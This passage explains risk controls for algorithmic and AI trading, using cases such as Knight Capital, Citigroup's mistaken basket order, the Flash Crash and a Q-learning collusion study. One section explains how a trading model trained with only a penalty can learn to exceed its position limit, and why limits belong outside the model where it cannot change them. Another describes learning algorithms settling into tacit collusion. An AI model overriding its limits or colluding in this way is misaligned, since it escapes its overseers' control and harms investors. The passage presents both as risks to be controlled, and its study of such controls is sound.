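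The error affected 608 of 1,421 portfolios and cost clients $216.8 million, or about $357,000 per affected portfolio. The firm repaid the money and paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the industry, also without admitting or denying the findings. The firm later agreed to pay investors another $65 million, as reported in Insurance Journal's *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million* (2011).

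No independent reviewer had checked the programmers' code, and the firm's simulations did not reveal the mistake. The firm could probably have caught it with a simple test, by raising the industry risk of some shares, leaving everything else the same, and checking whether the optimiser bought less of them. Shapley values might also have shown that industry risk contributed almost nothing to the optimiser's choices.

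Clients had complained that their portfolios held too much in certain industries. Staff blamed market volatility, which was easy to believe after the financial crisis. The complaints eventually led a team in London that reported to the chief investment officer to test the model. By August 2009 the team was close to finding the error, and in early September employees who knew about it admitted it to the team.

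Pittman (2017), a lawyer who had represented AXA Rosenberg, criticised the SEC's approach in *Quantitative Investment Models, Errors, and the Federal Securities Laws*. The paper argues that mistakes in building models are inevitable and that the law should treat them like mistakes in a human analyst's research. This is a fair point about the faulty code, but a much weaker defence of telling clients that the risk controls worked when people at the firm knew they didn't.

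### Copied forecasts at Two Sigma

Jian Wu built forecasting models at Two Sigma, a large hedge fund manager. The SEC alleges in *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) that Wu secretly changed at least 14 of them between November 2021 and August 2023, making them copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. He allegedly presented the models as original work and collected millions of dollars in bonuses.

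Copying even a good forecast changes how much the firm bets on it. Suppose a fund gives ten models equal weight. If three of them secretly copy a fourth, that forecast has a weight of 40% instead of 10%. The SEC alleges that Two Sigma bought and sold securities in amounts and concentrations it had not intended, which cost some clients at least $165 million.

Two Sigma repaid those clients. In January 2025, it also agreed to pay $90 million in penalties to settle SEC charges that it had failed to fix known weaknesses in its controls over the models. Wu faces criminal charges, and the SEC is also suing Wu for a penalty and the return of the money. Stempel reported for Reuters in September 2025 that prosecutors put Wu's gains at $23.5 million and described Wu as a fugitive.

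Reading the reasons for individual trades would probably not have exposed the changes, because the copied forecasts came from genuine models and would have looked sensible. Two ordinary controls would have been more likely to expose them: requiring a second person to approve every change to a model in use, and automatically checking whether supposedly different models had begun to produce the same forecasts.

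Neither case involved an AI too complex for anyone to understand, so both are better evidence for code review and restricted access than for replacing complex models with readable ones.

### When tests can replace explanations

*AI in Investment Management* (2025), a post on the blog of CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, argues that AI should support decisions but not make the final one. The post gives its author's opinion, not the institute's position. It criticizes GPT-type models for "pretended explainability" because they cannot explain how they reached a result. It argues that finance needs full transparency and control, so professionals must understand an investment idea deeply and take responsibility for it.

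Hidden risks are probably the best reason to want a model's decisions explained. In *Quant 4.0*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023) call deep-learning models black boxes and want better explanations partly to uncover such risks. A model might buy shares in 40 companies that span ten industries but all depend on low interest rates. If rates stayed low throughout the test data, the results would look excellent and would not reveal the danger. Someone who knew why the model chose those companies could see it in advance.

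But people's explanations of their own decisions are not a reliable standard either. French venture investors favoured founders from elite schools far more than those founders' prospects justified, and probably few of the investors would have given the school as their reason for investing. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* notes that people may also change a decision because they have to explain it. At AXA Rosenberg, people gave clients a plausible but misleading reason for their losses.

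A firm can rely on tests and strict limits instead of explanations. Suppose one system gives no reasons but has made 100,000 independent trades since its training ended, and automatic checks cap its positions at $100,000. Another gives a persuasive reason for every trade but has made only ten. The firm has much better evidence about the first system, and the caps apply whether or not anyone understands its forecasts.

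This reply works for market making, splitting large orders and other fast trading in liquid shares and currencies, where results arrive quickly and mistakes are usually cheap to reverse. People still need to understand the portfolio's overall risks, since results from calm markets are weak evidence of what would happen in a crash.

The argument in the CFA Institute post is stronger for venture capital, private equity and unusual buildings. A fund making these investments has few results to go on and can't easily reverse a purchase. It has to rely mostly on the reasoning behind the decision, so someone should check that reasoning before the fund commits its money. Tests and limits also give less protection for thinly traded bonds and small crypto tokens. The bonds have few recent prices to test against, and a limit on losses may not hold if the fund can't find a buyer.

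Slow strategies in liquid shares fall between these cases. The data are plentiful, but a fund that holds each share for months makes few independent bets. AXA Rosenberg traded liquid shares, and its error still went unnoticed for 26 months because poor returns could have had many other causes. A fund like this can let its program trade without approval for each order if someone other than the program's builders regularly changes the main inputs and checks that the portfolio responds as it should.

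## How much can be lost, and how losses are stopped

Ross Dawson lists high stakes among the reasons to leave a decision to a person. This makes sense for a $1 billion takeover, which people can examine for weeks before the buyer signs. But an automated trading system can lose hundreds of millions of dollars through orders that each look trivial, and nobody could approve them one by one.

The possible loss also depends on whether the investor borrows money or shares. A fund that buys $1 million of shares with its own money can lose at most $1 million. If it borrows another $4 million and buys $5 million of shares, a fall of 20% wipes out its own money, and a larger fall leaves it in debt. A short seller has no maximum loss. Selling 10,000 borrowed shares at $50 brings in $500,000, but if the price rises to $150, buying them back costs $1.5 million, for a loss of $1 million. An instruction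 to sell shares if they fall to $46 limits the loss only if someone is willing to buy near that price, and after bad news overnight, the first available price may be $40.

### When approval pays

Asking a person to approve a decision is worth the trouble when

chance of an error × chance the reviewer catches it × loss avoided > cost of the review + cost of the delay + cost of good decisions wrongly blocked

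The rule is a simplification, and the figures below are made up to illustrate it.

| | Small share order | Buyout of a company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of an error | 0.1% | 10% |
| Chance the reviewer catches it | 50% | 30% |
| Loss avoided | $500 | $60 million |
| Expected saving | $0.25 | $1.8 million |
| Cost of the review | $5 | $0.3 million |
| Cost of good decisions wrongly blocked | ignored | $0.9 million |

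Five minutes of a reviewer's time costs $5 at $60 an hour, so a five-minute review that saves 25 cents loses money even before counting the cost of the delay. The buyout review produces a net gain of $0.6 million. Its $0.9 million cost for blocked deals could arise if 90% of proposed deals are good, each good deal is worth $20 million, and reviewers wrongly reject one in 20 good deals.

The buyout result is fairly fragile. The review would cost more than it saved if reviewers caught fewer than 20% of the bad deals, or if the delay let rival bidders win another 5% of the good ones.

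The rule can also be used to set the order size above which approval is required. At the small order's error and detection rates, a $5 review is worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than $10,000. Under the square-root rule for market impact, buying and then reselling the wrong asset would cost that much for an order of about $2.4 million in the liquid share from the earlier example, but for an order of only about $280,000 in the small crypto token. A single dollar threshold for every market would therefore be too strict for the share or too loose for the token.

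### One fault in thousands of orders

The rule fails when errors share a cause. Suppose a program sends 10,000 of these small orders a day. If the errors are independent, about ten orders go wrong each day and the firm loses about $5,000, which it can treat as a running cost. If instead all the errors come from one software fault that appears on one day in 1,000 and spoils every order that day, the expected loss is still $5,000 a day, but the firm loses $5 million in a single day. A firm with $3 million of capital would go bankrupt.

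Under the rule, reviewing each order on its own isn't worthwhile in either case. But when the orders share a fault, catching one bad order can prevent the rest. A person who checked every 500th order would cost $100 a day and would need two checks on average to spot the fault. By then the program would have sent about 1,000 bad orders and lost $500,000 instead of $5 million. The expected saving is $4,500 a day.

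If the bad orders all push the price the same way, the loss also grows faster than the number of orders. Under the square-root rule, doubling the size of a mistaken purchase makes the loss about 2.8 times as large. A firm that looks only at the size of each order will therefore badly underestimate how much an automated system can lose through a single fault.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

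Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a software fault cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how it happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router took customers' orders and split them into smaller ones for the exchanges. It had once used a function called Power Peg, which Knight abandoned in 2003 but left on its servers. A counter stopped Power Peg once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and didn't test whether Power Peg would still stop.

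In July 2012, Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg. Knight installed the code on the router's servers over several days, but a technician missed one of the eight, and no second person checked the work.

From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff could have fixed the fault before the losses began, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

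When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer stopped when a customer's order was filled, so it kept buying and selling. Senior staff soon saw a large position building up in an account for trades the system couldn't match to an order. But the account held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

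Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes. By then, the router had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 a second. Knight owned $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

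The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. At that rate, stopping after two minutes would have limited the loss to about $20 million and saved about $440 million. The actual loss in the first two minutes was probably smaller, because the failed repair later made the fault worse and because market impact grows with position size.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions appeared, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. At the average pace, the unwanted positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. A firm might want a looser limit to avoid stopping the router by mistake, but the positions would have reached even a $100 million limit in well under a minute.

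### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

In May 2022, someone at Citigroup's London trading business made a mistake, and software caught most of it. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives nearly the same account of the incident as the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the regulator responsible for the soundness of large British financial firms.

A trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order form had one field for the dollar value and another for the number of index units. At 8:54 a.m., the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion and covered 349 stocks.

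The trader checked one box on the screen, which normally showed the basket's value. That box relied on a price feed that was unavailable that morning, so the software had filled in a price of −1. The box therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked right for a sale of $58 million. Other boxes showed the correct total, but the trader didn't look at them.

At 8:56, a window appeared with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The rest were soft blocks, which a trader can dismiss, and this trader dismissed them all with one click. One soft block, at the bottom of the list, should have warned that the basket was worth more than $100 million. Because of the missing prices, it showed only that the system couldn't find the value. A final window showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked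 "OK".

| What happened to the basket | Stock orders | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system rejected on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Trading system suspended during execution | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade at the end | 42 | $24.6 billion |

An algorithm began selling the remaining shares at 8:56:40, in small batches meant to be spread over the day. At 9:07, the trader looked at a separate risk screen, expecting Citigroup to own about $1.1 billion more in shares than it had sold. The screen instead showed a short position of $800 million that was growing quickly. The trader found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10:30. By then, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, including parts of orders that the system later suspended, and it lost $48 million.

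Two monitoring teams should have noticed sooner. The team responsible for the bank's own algorithmic orders was on leave, and another desk was covering for it. Within six seconds, that desk received 284 alerts about very large orders, all visibly linked to one trader. The desk called other traders and read the news to find out why the market was falling, but didn't raise the alarm. The second team's software had filtered out all but eight of the alerts it was supposed to monitor. This team e-mailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

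Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the London desk had none. The same block in London would have cancelled the entire basket before any shares were sold.

The Citigroup case therefore strongly supports automatic limits but only weakly supports human confirmation. The final window showed the trader a figure more than 3,000 times too large, but the trader was confirming their own order and had just seen the number they expected. A second person who hadn't typed the order would have had a better chance of noticing the error.

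### Controls from first release to shutdown

A pre-trade control is an automatic check that can block an order before it reaches the market. Firms combine these checks with other controls because each kind misses some errors. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, requires most of these controls in the EU.

The first control is a staged release, in which a firm starts a new program with little money and few shares, then raises its limits once the orders look right. RTS 6 requires firms to set limits in advance on the number of assets, the value and number of orders, the size of positions and the number of trading venues. Knight installed its code in stages, but the orders that used it arrived only on 1 August, so the earlier days tested very little. Sending a few of the new orders through one server at a time would have been safer, because the eighth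 server would then have failed on only those orders while the rest of the router was idle.

Limits on the size of each order stop the crudest mistakes, but they would have done little at Knight, where the average trade was about 100 shares. A firm also needs limits on the total position that all its orders create, including orders that haven't yet traded. Knight's position limits for some trading groups didn't count pending orders.

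Size limits often fail because firms set them too high. Citigroup's hard block on each stock was $2 billion, while the average stock order in the intended basket was about $166,000. After the incident, Citigroup cut this limit to $250 million and added a $4 billion block on whole baskets in London. The basket block is 69 times the sale the trader intended, so an order with one extra zero would still get through. Citigroup's traders sometimes need to place very large orders for clients, so it has a reason not to set the limits much lower, but this leaves smaller mistakes to warnings that a trader can dismiss.

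Price limits block orders too far from the current market price, or pause trading in a share after a large move. Knight's 9.5% price limit didn't cover opening-auction orders that arrived before the market opened, including the 212 that caused the trouble. Citigroup's system suspended orders in a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. In March 2020, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed the change for more than two years. At 15%, the control suspended only eight orders. A firm that loosens a limit in an emergency should give the change an expiry date.

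A message limit caps how many orders, changes and cancellations a program can send in a given time. The limit is hard to set for a busy router, because thousands of messages a second may be normal. Knight's fault would have stood out more clearly in the number of trades per customer order, which averaged nearly 19,000. RTS 6 also requires a cap on how many times a strategy can repeat. When a strategy reaches the cap, the system must switch off until a designated employee turns it back on.

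Stale-data checks stop a program from trading on old or missing prices. In October 2011, less than a year before its disaster, Knight ran a weekend test with artificial data. One desk's system was still using that data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The simplest check compares the time on each price with the current time and blocks orders if the gap is too long. It should also block orders if the price is missing. At Citigroup, the software replaced a missing price with −1 and let the order continue. RTS 6 requires firms to test whether an algorithm processes market data properly, but its list of pre-trade controls doesn't include a check for stale data.

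Requiring approval above a threshold means a person reviews only the few orders large enough to justify it. The threshold should apply to the total of related orders, or a program can avoid review by splitting a large purchase into smaller ones. The approver should be someone other than the person or program that proposed the trade. If a firm's controls block an order, RTS 6 allows the firm to send it only in exceptional cases, after the risk department has checked it and a designated person has authorised it.

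Independent reconciliation compares the program's own records with those of the exchange or broker. If the program's records show 10,000 shares and the broker's show 90,000, the firm should stop trading before it works out why. RTS 6 requires this comparison in real time when the exchange or broker supplies its records in real time. Part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete but never passed that information to the router. The SEC noted that Knight lacked even a check that compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it.

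The last control is the kill switch, which cancels a system's open orders and stops it from sending more. Under RTS 6, a firm must be able to cancel any or all of its open orders immediately. ESMA adds in its guidance that a single decision should be enough. The firm must also know which trader, client or algorithm sent each order, so that it can cancel the right ones.

A kill switch doesn't undo completed trades. After Knight's router stopped, the firm still had to close more than $6 billion of unwanted positions. Stopping can also create a new risk. If a program has bought $10 million of shares and is about to hedge them by selling index futures, a stop at that moment leaves the shares unhedged. If their daily volatility is 2%, the firm would typically gain or lose about $200,000 in a day. Someone therefore needs a plan for the remaining positions. In private markets a kill switch is of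 little use, since a signed contract usually binds the buyer.

### What the American and European rules require

The SEC adopted the main American rule on these controls, Rule 15c3-5, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar trading system, including brokers that let customers use their connection. A broker's controls must block orders that would put a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that have unreasonable prices or sizes or appear to be duplicates. The broker must write its controls down and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

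The rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed" and leaves the limits to each firm. It was already in force when Knight failed. Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that they complied, but the review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. After the loss in October 2011, Knight fixed the system that had failed but didn't ask whether others could also send bad orders. It later paid $12 million to settle charges over the August 2012 failure, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

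RTS 6, which applies to investment firms that trade with algorithms, adds more specific duties to the controls above. Firms must test new algorithms away from the live market. Once a year, they must check that their systems can handle twice the highest number of messages from the previous six months. Both the trader in charge and an independent risk team must monitor trading in real time, using systems that raise an alert within five seconds of a problem.

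A detailed rule doesn't guarantee that the controls work together. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time and not followed an order through all of them. The regulator had also criticised Citigroup's trading controls repeatedly in the four years before the error, although the bank had fixed most of the problems its own auditors and risk staff found. Citigroup paid about £62 million in fines to the two British regulators.

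These failures are little evidence of how well the rules work overall, because the public seldom hears about the bad orders that controls block. The losses that the rules have prevented are therefore hard to count. The EU's markets regulator reviewed firms' pre-trade controls in 2024 and found that most firms used them, but their practices varied and were not always robust.

That review led to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, published in February 2026. The briefing isn't binding, but it shows national regulators and firms how ESMA interprets the existing rules. Three points matter most for AI systems.

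A trade counts as algorithmic if an algorithm decides the order's price, timing or quantity, even if a person approves it, so adding human approval doesn't exempt a firm from the rules. ESMA also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. It lists retraining a machine-learning model and changing a risk threshold among the changes that may call for new tests. A firm that uses an outside supplier's algorithm must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. This could be difficult, given how few British firms claimed to understand their suppliers' systems deeply.

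In June 2026, the US SEC proposed changing the text of Rule 15c3-5 in *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026). The proposal would mainly abolish a separate rule that stops trading venues from executing orders at worse prices than those available elsewhere. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026) describes the changes to Rule 15c3-5 as conforming amendments, which would update its references to the abolished rule. They don't appear to weaken the limits on orders.

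### Why limits belong outside the model

A firm could build its limits into the trading program itself, for example by training a model to avoid positions above $100,000. This is convenient, but whatever makes the model choose a bad trade may also make it ignore or miscalculate the limit.

Power Peg's counter was this kind of internal limit. It worked while it was part of the function, but a later change to the code disconnected it, and nothing outside the router could block the orders. At Citigroup, the warning about the basket's total value used the same missing prices as the box that had misled the trader, so both failed. The hard blocks limited the number of shares to 200 million for each stock. They didn't need a price, so they could work even when the price feed failed.

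A limit can also fail if the model is only penalised for exceeding it. Suppose a firm trains a model to maximise profit and subtracts a $10,000 penalty whenever it holds more than $100,000 of one share. If the model forecasts an extra $15,000 of profit from a larger position, its training favours exceeding the limit. If the forecast is wrong, the firm is left with the large position that the limit was meant to prevent. A separate program that rejects orders over the limit would block the trade whatever the model forecast.

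The separate program should have its own record of positions, ideally from the broker. The trading model should have no permission to change the program's settings, and people who earn bonuses from the model's profits shouldn't be able to change them alone. RTS 6 applies this principle to firms that let clients trade through their connection to an exchange. Every client order must pass through the firm's own controls, even if the client has similar checks, and only the firm can set the limits. Zhu and Cai likewise call for controls in proportion to a system's trading authority. A model that only suggests trades needs few controls, while one that can send orders needs limits it can't alter.

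Outside limits can have faults too, and they don't check whether a trade is sensible. A program can lose money all year through small, properly priced orders that never trigger a block. Limits reduce the speed and size of a loss, which gives people a chance to notice and deal with the cause.

### Authority and time to act

The response window depends on how fast the losses grow:

Response window = loss the firm can bear ÷ loss per minute

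If Knight could have borne a loss of $20 million, its staff would have had about two minutes to notice the problem, decide that it was serious, find someone with the authority to stop the router and carry out the order. An alert within five seconds, as RTS 6 requires, would have helped, but the other steps could easily have taken longer than two minutes. If automatic limits had held losses to $100,000 a minute, they would have taken more than three hours to reach $20 million.

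Knight's monitoring left even less time to step in. The main screen sent no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so the person watching had to remember them. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy. A firm that relies on a human supervisor should test the whole sequence by raising a false alarm on an ordinary day and timing how long it takes until the orders would stop.

Having time to stop a loss is of little use to someone who lacks the authority to do it. RTS 6 requires risk staff to have enough authority to challenge the traders, and independent monitors must not report to the trader they are watching. But someone with formal authority may still hesitate, because stopping a large trading system is expensive and embarrassing if nothing is wrong. Knight's staff tried to find the cause first, and the router kept trading while they looked.

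A simple calculation shows why they should have stopped it sooner. Suppose an unnecessary stop would have cost Knight $200,000 in lost business, and one more minute of investigation would have cost $10 million if the fault was real. Stopping immediately would then have been the better choice if the chance of a real fault was even slightly above 2%. A firm can do this calculation in advance and turn it into a standing instruction, such as letting anyone on the desk stop the router, without first finding the cause, when its unexplained positions pass $10 million.

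## Effects on markets and on people outside the trade

A rule to stop an order router when its unexplained positions exceed $10 million protects the firm that sets the rule. Such limits don't measure losses to anyone else, and they sometimes increase those losses.

Suppose a fund buys $5 million of shares with $1 million of its own money and $4 million it has borrowed. Its rules let it hold shares worth up to five times its own money. If the shares fall by 5% to $4.75 million, its own money falls to $750,000. It can then hold only $3.75 million of shares, so it has to sell $1 million. If a hundred funds own the same share and follow the same rule, they sell $100 million, as much as the liquid share in the earlier examples trades in a day. The price falls again and the funds have to sell more, even though the supervisor at each fund sees a limit working as intended.

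Some trades also harm people who have no part in them, such as the patients of a nursing home that an investor buys. This harm may never reduce the investor's return, so a system can maximise the return without avoiding it.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in about five minutes and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. Staff of the SEC and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published the main official account that September. It is one of the documents in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

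Investors were already nervous. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, describes bad economic news from Europe and sellers struggling to find buyers by mid-afternoon. At 2:32 p.m., a fund manager began selling 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a fall. It could have negotiated one large trade or had a person manage the sale. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, it instead used an algorithm that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

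The rule uses high volume as a sign that there are plenty of buyers. In a made-up example, real investors trade 20,000 contracts a minute, so the algorithm sells 1,800. If fast traders buy some of those contracts and pass them back and forth, volume might rise to 60,000. The algorithm then sells 5,400 a minute, although no new investor has arrived.

Similarly, high-frequency traders bought many of the contracts at first that afternoon, then started selling. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The algorithm finished its sale in about 20 minutes, an average of 3,750 contracts a minute. The same manager had sold this many contracts in a day once before, using manual orders and algorithms that took account of price and time, and that sale took more than five hours.

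By 2:45, offers to buy the futures had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange's system then paused trading in them for five seconds. When trading restarted, prices steadied and began to rise, even though the algorithm was still selling.

By then, the fall had spread to individual shares, because traders who profit from price gaps between futures and shares had bought the cheap futures and sold the shares. Many firms' systems stopped trading automatically when prices moved too far, so that people could check the data. These checks were needed because the New York Stock Exchange's quotes for 1,665 securities ran 5 to 20 seconds late, or more, for over five minutes, according to ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010). But each firm that stopped also withdrew its offers to buy. Some orders to sell then met placeholder offers of one cent,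 which market makers had never expected anyone to accept.

The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. An investor whose standing instruction had sold a share at half its normal price still bore the loss, because the price had moved by less than 60%.

### Disputes about the cause

The size of the sale alone does not explain the crash. An average of about 2.4 million of these contracts traded each day that week before the crash, so the order was about 3% of daily volume. With a daily volatility of 2%, the square-root rule predicts a price fall of about 0.35%. However, the rule assumes normal conditions and a moderate pace of selling, and neither was true of this sale.

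Researchers disagree about how much high-frequency traders contributed to the crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) used records that identified each trading account and found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. An earlier version of the paper concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash but had made the volatility worse. A firm that checked only whether its program was behaving normally would have found nothing wrong.

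Researchers also disagree about whether anyone could have seen the crash coming. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011), in *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"*, argued that their measure of one-sided trading was unusually high for hours beforehand. Andersen and Bondarenko (2014), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, found that the measure peaked only after the crash and added little to what volume and volatility already showed. If Andersen and Bondarenko are right, supervisors had only minutes to respond.

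In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from a house in west London, with placing large orders and cancelling them before they could be filled. Prosecutors said these orders had contributed to the crash, and Sarao later pleaded guilty to this kind of manipulation. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, thought the orders were unlikely to have caused the crash and put more weight on how the fund manager's algorithm sold into a fragile market.

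### How trading halts work

The five-second pause gave buyers time to return and interrupted the loop between volume and selling. US exchanges have since added automatic halts for individual shares. They already had market-wide halts, introduced after the 1987 crash, but prices on 6 May 2010 didn't fall far enough to trigger them. The exchanges later lowered those thresholds.

For each share, the exchanges set a band around its average price over the past five minutes. The band is 5% either way for most large companies during most of the day, so if the average is $50, nobody can trade below $47.50 or above $52.50. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. It restarts with an auction, which collects orders and matches as many as possible at one price.

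The market-wide halt stops all share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close. A 13% fall stops trading again, and a 20% fall ends it for the day. The 7% halt was triggered four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

A halt gives every firm more time to respond. In 15 minutes, people can read the news, check whether their programs have correct prices and decide which programs to switch off. They can do little for a fund that has borrowed too much, because it will still have to sell when trading restarts.

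Trading halts can also cause trouble. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. Many investors seem to have rushed to sell before the market could shut, and the authorities suspended the rule after it closed the market twice in four days. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. Traders then struggled to price funds that held the halted shares. Crypto exchanges have no common halt, so if one stops trading a token, the price can keep falling on the others.

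### Algorithms that learn not to compete

A market can also work badly without crashing. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which trading algorithms earned more than competition should allow, although they had no agreement and no way to communicate.

The market contains a few speculators who know what an asset is worth. It also has noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, and a market maker, who sets the price after seeing the total of everyone's orders. The speculators profit from the gap between the asset's value and its price, but their purchases narrow that gap.

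A simplified example shows why speculators are tempted to limit their buying. An asset is worth $112, its price starts at $100, and the price rises by $1 for every 1,000 shares they buy.

| A buys | B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | $108 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | $106 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| 4,500 | 3,000 | $107.50 | $20,250 | $13,500 |

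If each speculator considers only its own profit from this trade, each buys 4,000 shares. Both would earn more if each bought 3,000, but either could then gain by secretly buying 4,500. When both buy only 3,000, other investors trade at a price $6 from the true value instead of $4.

Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with an estimated value for every order size in every situation it can recognise. After each trade, it updates one entry:

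New estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just made + discounted value of the best next step)

The number α sets how much weight the latest trade gets. The program usually picks the order size with the highest estimate. It sometimes tries a random size instead, but less often as training continues.

The programs learned to hold back in two ways. In markets with little noise, they learned to punish each other. The price reveals roughly how much everyone bought, so a program can hold back after a modest price rise and trade aggressively after a large one. In the example, a speculator that cheats gains $2,250 once. If the other responds with two rounds of normal competition, the cheat loses $2,000 in each, for a net loss of $1,750. Without being told about punishment, the programs found through trial and error that small orders earned more after modest price moves and large orders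 earned more after big ones.

This fails when noise traders often move the price, because nobody can tell whether a move came from cheating or chance. It also fails when too few investors trade against price moves while ignoring news about the asset's value. The speculators then have to trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know, and the price reflects little of how anyone behaved.

In those markets, the programs held back because of a learning error. Suppose a program values an order for 4,000 shares at $16,000 and one for 3,000 at $15,000. Noise traders then happen to buy 7,500 shares, and the large order loses $14,000. If α is 0.1 and we ignore future trades, the estimate for the large order drops to $13,000. The program stops placing large orders, so it gets no new results to correct the estimate. Had the noise traders sold 7,500 shares instead, the estimate would have risen to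 $19,000, but the program would have kept placing large orders and their ordinary results would have brought it back down. Once both programs have wrongly abandoned the large order, each earns $18,000.

Dou and colleagues call the punishment mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the learning error "artificial stupidity". In both cases, having fewer speculators increased collusion, and more collusion meant lower liquidity and less accurate prices. But reducing noise strengthened the punishment mechanism and weakened the learning error. A regulator that made prices easier to read could therefore reduce one problem and worsen the other.

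Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues say there was none. They also accept that some earlier researchers would not count the learning error as collusion. The objection to the word is reasonable, but it doesn't change the cost to other investors. The lack of an agreement matters more in court, because competition cases depend mainly on evidence of communication or shared intent.

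The simulation shows only that this can happen. In it, the speculators know the asset's value exactly, the market's basic conditions never change, and no new competitor enters to take the excess profit. Real trading firms use more complex systems and keep testing new strategies, which could correct the learning error. Language models also have knowledge of markets from their training, so they could behave better or worse than a program that starts with a table of arbitrary values.

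People can arrive at the same result. Christie and Schultz (1994) found that Nasdaq dealers almost entirely avoided half of the available price steps when quoting many leading shares, which kept spreads wide.

If two firms' programs learned to hold back from competing with each other, a supervisor at either firm would see steady profits, modest orders and no contact with competitors. Only someone with records from both firms, usually an exchange or a regulator, could look for the pattern.

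### Whether AI makes investors move together

Investors herd when they buy or sell the same things at the same time. AI could lead to herding if firms rent the same few models, feed them the same news and get the same answer. In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warns that agents could amplify volatility if they respond alike to the same triggers.

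AI could also make investors less alike. Funds that train their own models on different data may find different trades, while human managers often read the same research and fear falling behind the same rivals. The shrinking lead of early AI hedge funds doesn't show whether they trade alike, because competition could reduce their returns even if they owned different shares. A better test would remove the effects of the general market and common investment styles from each fund's returns, then check whether the remaining returns move together more among AI funds than among other hedge funds. It would need to examine bad days separately, since funds can look unrelated for years and then sell together.

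In August 2007, computer-driven share funds may have forced one another to sell. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of the kind many of these funds used. It lost almost 7% in three days, while the overall market moved much less, and regained most of the loss on the fourth day. Khandani and Lo suggest that one or more large funds had to sell quickly, which hurt others with similar holdings and made them sell too. People designed and monitored those strategies, but they couldn't see how much their competitors' portfolios overlapped with their own.

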